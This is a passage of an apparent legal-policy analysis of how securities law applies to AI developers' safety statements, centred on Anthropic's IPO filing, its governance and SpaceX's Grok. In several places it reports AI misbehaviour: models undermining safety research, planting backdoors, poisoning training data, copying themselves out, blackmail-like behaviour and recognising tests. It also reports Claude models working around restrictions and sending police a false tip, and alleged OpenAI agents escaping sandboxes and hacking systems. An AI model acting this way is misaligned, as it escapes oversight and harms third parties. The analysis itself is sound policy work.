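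Securities law does not require a company to put a number on such a risk, and a number would make only a limited difference under the *Basic* test. Under that test, the size of a possible event is its effect on the company, and a shareholder can't lose more than the whole investment. The test therefore treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction the same as a 10 percent chance of an ordinary bankruptcy.

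### What the public already knew

People who follow Anthropic's technical publications would have recognized most of the warnings about its models. The company publishes a system card with each major model, describing the tests and their results, and issues broader risk reports several times a year.

| Warning in the registration statement | Earlier publication by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Models could undermine safety research | Risk report public by April 2026, which covers deliberate undermining of safety research |
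| Models could plant weaknesses in the company's systems | Same report, on hidden "backdoors" in code |
| Models could corrupt the training of later models | Same report, on poisoned training data |
| Models could operate outside the company's controls | Same report, on models that copy themselves out or run in secret inside the company |
| AI research could outpace safeguards | Risk report public by February 2026, with a chapter on automated research |
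| Models have shown behavior resembling blackmail | System card for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
| Models can recognize tests | System card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 |

The technical reports are also more useful on these subjects. The April report considers each route to harm separately, gives an overall assessment of the risk, and lists observations that would change Anthropic's mind. The February report describes how Anthropic was already using models for research and what it was doing about the dangers. A prospectus describes the same dangers as things that "could" happen. However, the company is liable under Section 11 for what it says there, which gives investors some reason to trust those statements more.

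Anthropic's filing revealed far more about money and control. Before the filing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) listed among the main unknowns whether the founders would control the company and whether its Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported from unnamed sources that the founders would get extra votes for the first time. The registration statement confirmed the extra votes and set out their terms.

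It also replaced estimates with exact figures. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4 percent, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. SpaceX's filing had already disclosed Anthropic's contract to buy computing from SpaceX, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* put it at a reported $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, is also one of Anthropic's largest customers, according to Ortutay.

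### Who can hold back a model

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This makes it easier for them to justify giving up profit for safety, but it does not require them to do so. Delaware law protects any balance they strike if the decision is informed, disinterested and not irrational. Only shareholders can sue over that decision, so someone harmed by a model has no claim under this duty. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

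*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) uses the filing and the company's policies to examine who could delay a release that Anthropic's revenue depends on. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team examines what the model could do for cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risk, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether the risk assessment and the release plan are adequate.

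| Who | Formal power | What it means for a release |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Final judgment on risk assessments and release plans | Can delay or approve a model |
| Board of seven directors | Supervises management, with a committee on safety and risk | Can overrule or replace the chief executive |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | Mostly indirect, through the directors it picks |
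| Seven founders, through one special share | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which fills the other three seats | Can defeat any ordinary shareholder resolution |
| Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters | None on a particular release |
| Public shareholders | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Almost none |
| Amazon, Google and other holders of non-voting shares | Contract rights only | Could apply financial pressure |

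The Trust consists of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Choosing one of the Trust's four directors requires additional approval. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic expressly denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Sharma describes a narrow exception, in which both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if the case for releasing a model rests heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk that other companies' AI already creates.

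That exception could matter a good deal, because Anthropic has moved toward this kind of argument. In the current version of its scaling policy, Anthropic says it used to promise to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The reasoning is plausible, but any developer could use it to justify almost any release while its rivals continue. Requiring the Trust's approval is therefore a real check, if the trustees are willing to refuse.

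It is hard to judge whether they would refuse. Anthropic says the trustees are experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four current trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for research on AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's view. They may still be good at resisting pressure from managers, but they would need to rely on other people to interpret the test results.

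The founders' special share belongs to a company owned by seven of them. It carries no right to profits, and new share issues cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. It expires if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days. Dina (2026) noticed in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that an eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not a member.

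Ordinary shareholders cannot force Anthropic to rush out a model or to slow down. A proposal asking for a report on AI risk, like those at Microsoft and Alphabet, would fail at Anthropic without the founders' support. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust's independence depends partly on people who own shares and would lose money if the company fell behind.

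The founders have similar incentives. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

Outside investors would also find it hard to enforce the Trust's rules. Sharma explains that under the trust agreement, they must hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of voting shares for a year before suing, and keep that stake until the case ends. At the offer price, the stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The company, the trustees and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties whose conduct would most likely be in dispute.

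Sharma suggests that boards ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. The prospectus allows a rough estimate for Anthropic. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the 12 months after September 30, or around $17 billion per 90 days. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and it would still earn money from its existing models during a delay. It could therefore afford a short pause, but a long one would be harder because its commitments total roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing, and falling behind its competitors would make them harder to pay.

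Suppliers could add to that pressure. Several companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately also sell it chips or computing capacity, and their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### SpaceX beside Anthropic

SpaceX has no comparable body to choose its directors. Elon Musk's shares carry ten votes each, and holders of that class elect a majority of the board, so he can fill most of the seats himself.

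| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI models | Grok, through xAI | Claude |
| State of incorporation | Texas | Delaware, as a public benefit corporation |
| Length of risk factors | About 38 of 277 pages | 93 of 335 pages |
| Who decides general shareholder votes | Musk | Seven founders |
| Who elects most directors | Musk | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Mandatory arbitration of investors' fraud claims | Yes, for claims under the 1934 Act | No clause reported |

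SpaceX had to cover its rockets and satellites in those 38 pages as well as xAI and Grok, so it had much less room for AI. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes" in its risk factors, which implies that SpaceX's filing, published five months earlier, did not go as far in warning about Grok. The two companies train the same general kind of technology, and Item 105 requires both to disclose material risks. If only one describes a threat to humanity, the difference probably reflects the companies' beliefs and legal strategies more than their models.

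SpaceX was the first major company to use the SEC's new arbitration policy in an initial public offering, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). Its bylaws also bar class actions in any forum. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains that 1933 Act claims over the offering itself can still go to a Texas business court. Anthropic does not appear to have adopted an arbitration clause, and as a Delaware company it would have had difficulty adopting one.

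### Candor, caution or salesmanship

Commentators disagree about the value of Anthropic's warnings. Mills considers the filing "unusually candid" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told the Associated Press that such openness is one of the strengths of American capital markets.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misalignment mostly as a routine engineering problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal business as its mission allows. He also finds that its core plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and that it says it would otherwise lose to its rivals. In September, Amodei had published an essay calling for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development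 of the most advanced models. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does.

Mills and Mowshowitz compare the filing with different things. It is remarkably frank compared with other companies' prospectuses, but restrained compared with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Ortutay recalls Amodei's warning in September that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. An investor who read only the prospectus would learn that such systems could cause great harm, but not that Anthropic's chief executive thought this ability might be less than a year away.

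A more cynical explanation is that lawyers wrote the warnings to protect the company. The safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings, so the protection for Anthropic's predictions depends on the warnings attached to them. Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". With staff members publicly discussing extinction, leaving the subject out would have been reckless. A warning protects a company only if it describes the danger that materializes, so a lawyer's caution can lead to the same disclosure as honesty. The legal motive is a good explanation for why existential risk appears at all, but it doesn't explain the restraint that Mowshowitz complains about, since a blunter warning would have protected the company at least as well.

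Marketing may explain some of that restraint. Ortutay writes that enormous risk and enormous potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. In their letter to investors, the founders describe the company as set up largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. For a reader who accepts that account, the danger is a reason to buy the shares, as long as it seems manageable.

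In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, argues that Anthropic counts harms only where they might become a cost to the company. He compared the prospectus with his own register of 103 AI risks and found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" disclosing who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

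Some of Chakravorti's examples have little to do with Anthropic, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that flagged people by mistake. A prospectus is also supposed to cover risks to investors, which means much of his complaint is about the law. But Anthropic has chosen to be a public benefit corporation, which has to report more than most companies. Delaware requires it to tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has served its public purpose and the people it affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures on this have described effort rather than results. Anthropic could include measured results in its next report without any change in the law.

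## Whether a false statement about model safety could be securities fraud

A false statement about an AI model's safety can be securities fraud under the same rules as a false statement about the safety of a dam or an aircraft, but no court appears to have applied those rules to a frontier developer. By early December 2026, no investor appears to have filed a securities suit against Anthropic, which had been listed for about two weeks, or SpaceX, which had been listed for about six months.

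Charles River Associates' *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) links the growing number of AI suits to gaps between what companies told the market and how their business or technology performed. A plaintiff suing over safety would need to show that what a developer said about a model differed from what the developer knew from testing or using it.

### Opinions about risk

Much of what developers publish about safety is judgment, such as the overall assessments in Anthropic's Risk Reports. An investor can't check a statement that the risk is very low, as Massey's shareholders could check an accident rate.

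The Supreme Court dealt with statements of opinion in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from them. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still break the law if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it is misleading because it leaves out something about its basis. Kagan's example of the last was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

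By the same logic, if a developer says it believes a model could not help someone build a biological weapon, it implies that it has looked into the question. Investors could call the opinion misleading if the developer had run no relevant test, or if its own biology team had reached the opposite conclusion.

Kagan wrote that a company need not mention a single junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved the practice, even if the junior lawyer was right. A developer could make the same argument about a researcher who resigns in alarm, but the argument would be weaker if the researcher ran the team that did the testing.

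### Silence, half-truths and risks that have already happened

After *Macquarie*, a developer that says nothing about a failed test is mostly safe from private suits under Rule 10b-5(b). But if a developer publishes a system card reporting that a model refused 99 percent of dangerous requests, and leaves out the category of request the model handled worst, the figure could be a half-truth, much like Presto's completion rate.

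Redactions raise the same problem. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an outside reviewer must sometimes decide whether Anthropic's redactions materially change a Risk Report's conclusions. A court would ask a similar question about a half-truth. The requirement applies only to heavily redacted reports on models above a very high level of ability. According to Anthropic (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able since April to request outside review of Risk Reports.

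The law is less settled on warnings that something "could" happen when it already has. In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Investors alleged that an internal memo warned of trouble with regulators if the news got out, and that senior executives decided to keep quiet. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states let the investors' lawsuit proceed. Alphabet argued that it had already fixed the flaw, but the court thought the damage to users' trust could outlast the repair. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

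The same court went further in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when it allegedly knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica already had. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business at the time of the warning, but the court held that the warning could still mislead investors about whether misuse had occurred. The ruling stands because the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in November 2024.

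Courts elsewhere are more lenient. In a 2015 ruling on the restaurant company Yum Brands, the appeals court for Ohio and nearby states wrote that risk factors are not meant to describe current harms, and Judge Shah quoted that sentence in the Boeing case. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, so investors could probably sue them where the stricter rule applies.

### When safety data become material

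Evidence of dangerous model behavior is often thin, perhaps a handful of alarming transcripts from thousands of test runs. *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) involved similarly thin evidence about Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70 percent of Matrixx's sales. Researchers and doctors had told the company about users who lost their sense of smell. Matrixx publicly called reports linking Zicam to the loss unfounded, and later argued that the cases could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant.

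The justices unanimously rejected that cutoff. Regulators and doctors act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might too. But the Court also said that a company need not disclose every bad report about a product, and that courts should consider the reports' source, content and context. A developer therefore can't dismiss three sabotage attempts in 10,000 runs as immaterial just because three is a small number. It could more plausibly call them immaterial if the attempts were feeble or the test was unrealistic.

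The *Basic* formula creates a bigger problem for catastrophic risks, because it counts only losses to shareholders, who can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm to the public, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. If the developer is worth $1.75 trillion, close to the $1.77 trillion at which SpaceX went public according to Consumer Finance Monitor, its shareholders' expected loss is at most $1.75 billion. The formula leaves out the other $8.25 billion.

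Even an expected loss of $1.75 billion is only 0.1 percent of the company's value. If an event would wipe out a company, the expected loss as a share of the company's value equals the probability of the event. Accountants often start by asking whether an error exceeds 5 percent of the figure it affects, although the SEC warns them not to treat this as a rule. A 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin would fall far below that threshold, while the 10 to 25 percent chance that Dario Amodei gives for AI destroying humanity would be well above it.

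A safety problem can still matter to investors when the chance of a catastrophe is tiny. New models drive Anthropic's revenue, so a failed test that delays a major release by three months could be material. Investors would have their strongest case if the company misstated a safety fact that threatened sales.

### Generic assurances

The Supreme Court considered how to treat vague assurances in *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021). Goldman had said that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had procedures for handling conflicts of interest. Its shares fell in 2010 when the SEC accused it of selling clients an investment that a hedge fund had helped pick and was betting against. Shareholders argued that the earlier statements had kept the share price too high.

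The Court told judges to consider how generic a statement is when they decide whether it affected the share price. If the statement was vague and the later bad news was specific, the fall in price is weak evidence that the statement had kept the price high. In 2023 an appeals court applied this reasoning and threw out the shareholders' class action. A developer that says it takes safety seriously and then suffers a specific failure would have the same defense.

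The table applies these rules to invented examples of what a developer might publish.

| Statement | Likely treatment | What investors would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of our work" | Puffery | Very hard to challenge |
| "The model refused 99 percent of requests in this test" | Fact | A different result, or a misleading choice of requests |
| "We believe the risk of sabotage is very low" | Opinion | Disbelief, no real inquiry, or a hidden contrary finding |
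| "We will pause if we can't control the risk" | Promise | That the developer never meant to keep it |
| "A model could evade our controls", written after one has | Possibly misleading, depending on the court | That the developer knew, and that the earlier event mattered |

### Whether a system card reaches investors

Rule 10b-5 covers only deception "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security. A developer might argue that its system cards fall outside the rule because it writes them for researchers and customers. A 1998 drug case suggests that this defense would fail for a listed company. Carter-Wallace had advertised an epilepsy drug, Felbatol, in medical journals, and patients later developed a deadly blood disorder. The federal appeals court in New York held that technical advertisements in such journals could meet the "in connection with" requirement, because stock analysts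 may use them to value a company.

That reasoning applies well to a system card, which is a detailed technical account of a company's main product. A developer that sells to businesses partly on safety can expect analysts to read it. The ruling on BP's spill plan, which BP had filed with another regulator, supports the same conclusion. However, a false test result in a system card would create Section 11 liability only if the developer repeated or incorporated it in the registration statement.

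Private developers' shares don't trade daily, but every funding round is a sale of securities. The best-known example of safety-related fraud on private investors is Theranos, which raised more than $700 million with false claims about its blood tests. In January 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding the patients whose health depended on the tests.

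Investors in a private company can't use the presumption of reliance from *Basic*, since the shares don't trade in an efficient market where the price would reflect a false statement. Each investor has to show that the statement influenced its decision to buy. A fund that studied a system card before investing could show this, but a fund that invested because of revenue growth probably could not. Large investors can also have the developer guarantee certain facts in the purchase contract, then sue for breach if those facts prove false.

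### What executives knew, and why the price fell

In the Boeing litigation, many claims failed because investors could not show that senior executives knew what was happening in the factory. An AI developer's leaders would often have trouble claiming the same ignorance. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on each risk assessment, staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports, and the Trust gets regular briefings. These safety arrangements also create a record of who knew what.

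Scienter would be harder to show where the evidence is ambiguous. When a model breaks a rule in a test, researchers may disagree about whether it was pursuing a goal of its own or had misunderstood the task. An executive who sincerely believes the model misunderstood has not committed fraud, even if that belief is wrong. A developer could also publish a false result in good faith if a model behaved well only because it recognized the test.

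Investors must also show that the lie caused their loss. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price for a share does not by itself prove this. The price usually has to fall when the truth comes out, or when the hidden danger causes harm. If a developer admits that it misreported a safety test and its share price doesn't fall, its shareholders have no damages to claim. The size of the penalty therefore depends on how traders view safety, and they may not care about a near miss.

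### A $12.7 billion claim under Section 11

Scienter and reliance matter much less for a false statement in a registration statement. Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. Suppose that the registration statement contained a material falsehood about safety, and that the shares were worth $70 when investors sued. For people who still held their shares, Section 11 sets damages at the difference between the price they paid, up to the offering price, and the value on the day of the suit:

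**($83 − $70) × 980 million shares = $12.74 billion**

That would be about 16 percent of what the public paid for the shares and more than 60 times Boeing's SEC penalty.

The real sum would probably be lower, because the calculation assumes that every share still belongs to someone who can claim the full $13. People who had sold above $83 could claim nothing. Anthropic could also reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If it showed that $10 of the $13 came from a general slump in technology shares, the total would drop to $2.94 billion. Investors who still held their shares would have no damages if the shares were worth more than $83 when they sued, even if the false statement was serious.

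Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement. The workplace messaging company Slack listed in 2019 without a conventional offering. It registered 118 million shares, but holders could also sell 165 million unregistered shares from the first day. An investor, Fiyyaz Pirani, sued but could not show whether his shares were registered. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that he had to show they were, and in 2025 the appeals court ordered the suit dismissed.

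Tracing is easier after a conventional offering like Anthropic's, because early investors and employees usually have to wait several months before they can sell. Until then, almost every share on the market is covered by the registration statement. Once the older shares are trading too, someone who buys on the exchange may never be able to prove which kind they own. Far fewer people would therefore be able to sue over a safety problem that comes to light two years after the offering than over one that surfaces in the first months.

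### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, dropped that language. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of its plans for stronger ones into recommendations for the industry.

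A broken promise is fraud only if it was false when the company made it. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a Hong Kong company committed securities fraud when it sold an option to buy shares while secretly intending never to honor it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic made its 2023 commitment while secretly planning to abandon it.

Investors could more plausibly argue that the commitment was a half-truth. Anthropic's policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the policy's first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that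 the promise was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way. But a court would probably say that an investor putting in millions of dollars should have read the footnote.

The timing makes a suit even harder. Only private investors could have bought Anthropic's shares while the old promise was in effect. People who bought in the November offering could read the new policy before buying. Anyone who invested before February would also need to show that dropping the promise reduced the value of their shares. The change may have increased their value, because it left Anthropic free to keep releasing models.

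A numerical commitment helps investors hold a company to its word only if the company says exactly what the number covers. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and said it would commit 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. After the team broke up in 2024, the company told senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across OpenAI, not just that team.

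Statements about the present are easier to test. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. If Anthropic had told investors that it had met every requirement, the statement would have been false and easy to disprove. But the lapses might not have been material, since Anthropic said they posed minimal risk.

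The current policy contains similar statements. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "no hard commitments", which would make it difficult to sue the company for missing one. But in April 2026 it said that it had achieved two of them, a claim that a court could check.

### The unintended actions at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

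The report came out 17 days before Anthropic's public filing and almost six weeks before its shares began trading, which weakens any claim that Anthropic hid these events from people who bought in the offering. Anthropic also disclosed actual incidents in the registration statement, which helps it avoid the problem Alphabet had with purely hypothetical warnings. To bring a plausible suit, investors would need evidence that Anthropic knew about a worse incident and left it out, or that its own staff had not considered the impact minimal, and no such evidence appears to be public.

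The OpenAI incident in July was more serious. In a lawsuit filed in November, four nonprofit groups allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked into another organization's platform. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The groups also say that OpenAI agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. No court has ruled on these allegations.

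OpenAI had no public shareholders to mislead, and no securities rule required it to announce the escape. It could still have deceived private investors if it sold them shares while knowingly making the false claim that its agents could not leave their test environments. Nothing public shows that it did. The registration statement that OpenAI has been preparing poses a greater legal risk. If OpenAI warns there that agents "could" escape without saying that some have, investors could cite the Alphabet and Facebook rulings in a Section 11 claim.

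### Grok's safety and the states

On November 23, 2026, news outlets reported that Virginia and Oregon had sued SpaceX over sexual images that users made with Grok, including images depicting children. The states allege that SpaceX broke consumer protection laws by falsely marketing Grok and its social network X as generally safe, according to The News International's *Two States sue SpaceX over Grok-generated deepfakes and alleged safety failures* (2026). They seek civil penalties. SpaceX had not commented on the suits but had previously said that Grok has appropriate protections and strict controls.

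The states don't need to find anyone who bought shares, and they can sue even if SpaceX's share price never falls. Shareholders would have a harder time suing over the same marketing. A claim that a product is generally safe is much like Boeing's "as safe as any airplane", which Judge Shah considered too general. A statement that SpaceX had strict controls is somewhat more specific, and shareholders could challenge it if the company's staff had reported that the controls did not work.

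Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he gave such warnings. He sued in a California court on June 9, days before SpaceX listed. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in Grok. *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that he also feared Grok would spread information about weapons of mass destruction. His claims remain unproven. If he has emails showing that executives received specific warnings, investors could use them as evidence of scienter, but would still have to find a statement to investors that those warnings contradicted.

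The arbitration clause and class-action ban in SpaceX's bylaws also make it harder for shareholders to sue. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, writes in Bloomberg Government that the process resembles a trial in most ways, because arbitrators must give reasons and courts can review their legal errors, but that shareholders must bring their claims individually. If more than three shareholders bring similar claims within three years, only the first claim goes ahead while the others wait, and its result does not bind them. Shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf must own at least 3 percent of the stock, a stake Manesh valued at about $37 billion.

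An investor who lost $2,000 because of a false claim about Grok could not sensibly sue alone. Fortune (2026) quotes an investor letter protesting that SpaceX was removing "the lawsuit structure essential to remedying widespread harms". Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* reports that class actions returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024, compared with $345 million from SEC enforcement. Labaton has a stake in the argument because it represents investors in such suits, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

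SpaceX's bylaws may not survive a court challenge. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* say that someone will certainly challenge them, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. The ban on class actions looks weakest for claims over the offering, because those claims stay in a Texas court, where federal arbitration law gives the ban less support. If courts uphold the ban, Anthropic might consider a similar one. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026) argues that Delaware's 2025 statute does not forbid companies to send federal securities claims to arbitration, contrary to what many lawyers assume.

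California has a more direct remedy. Its 2025 law requiring developers to report critical safety incidents also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, whether or not they have shareholders, and doesn't have to prove that an investor lost money. But $1 million is far less than the $12.7 billion in the Section 11 example, so securities law remains the larger financial threat to a listed developer.

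### Employees who report false claims

Under a program that Congress created in 2010, a whistleblower whose original information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money. The SEC also bans companies, including private ones, from obstructing whistleblowers, such as by making them waive those awards. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for requiring such waivers.

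In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI for similar conduct. They alleged that its agreements made employees waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had removed some restrictive terms for departing employees. The SEC does not appear to have announced any case over the complaint. If the allegations were true, OpenAI had discouraged employees from talking to regulators, though they were best placed to say whether its safety claims were accurate.

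Federal protection against retaliation has large gaps. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud, including to a manager. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it protects only people who have already reported to the SEC. Under both laws, the employee must reasonably believe that the company is breaking a securities or fraud law, for instance by misreporting a model's test results to investors. Reporting only that a model is dangerous is not enough.

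Kim left xAI in September 2025, while it was private, and the reported legal grounds for his complaints include consumer protection and rules on weapons and explosives, but not securities fraud. In January 2026, too late to cover Kim, California separately began protecting some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, mainly staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks.

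Companies can add their own protections. In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded policy on reporting breaches of its scaling policy. Employees can report anonymously and can now ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help the company find its own mistakes, but an internal channel cannot replace reporting to the SEC if senior executives are responsible for the false statement.

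### Whether liability encourages candor

A developer's candid statements about AI risk can be used against it in court. Nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12 to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The groups allege that the companies are knowingly endangering the public. They are not suing as shareholders or claiming securities fraud. They rely heavily on the companies' own words as evidence, quoting Sam Altman on the end of the world, Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

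They also quote an amendment that Anthropic filed to its registration statement two days earlier, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that every frank warning will be used as evidence in court. But removing the warning from the prospectus would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits for omitting it.

Securities law does not require a developer to publish test results on its website, and each specific figure it publishes is one more statement that could be false. A developer therefore has the same reason as a mining company to prefer statements about its values over specific figures. Williams and Freund describe a similar incentive in Anthropic's old policy. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards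 or a pause.

Research on financial disclosure does not clearly show whether the threat of shareholder suits makes companies disclose more or less. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies told investors less after shareholders sued them. Thomas Bourveau and two colleagues found in 2018 that companies disclosed more after states made one type of shareholder suit harder to bring. But Joel Houston and three colleagues reported in 2019 that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when the risk of a suit fell and more when it rose, perhaps because early warnings of bad news help prevent suits. These studies mostly concern earnings, which companies have to report eventually. A developer may never have to report a failed safety test, so it has less to gain from announcing one early.

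The effect of liability probably depends on where the developer makes the statement. Liability encourages candor in a prospectus, as Anthropic's filing suggests. It also encourages developers to make their system cards accurate, but it gives them a reason to publish less. Anthropic and its competitors still publish system cards because customers, regulators and researchers expect them, and those expectations may matter more than the fear of a suit. That could change after the first large settlement over a safety statement.

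Aviation regulators handle the same conflict by protecting people who report. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. California's confidential incident reports give AI developers some of the same protection. A developer that describes a near miss on its own website doesn't have that protection, and shareholders can use any errors in the description against it.
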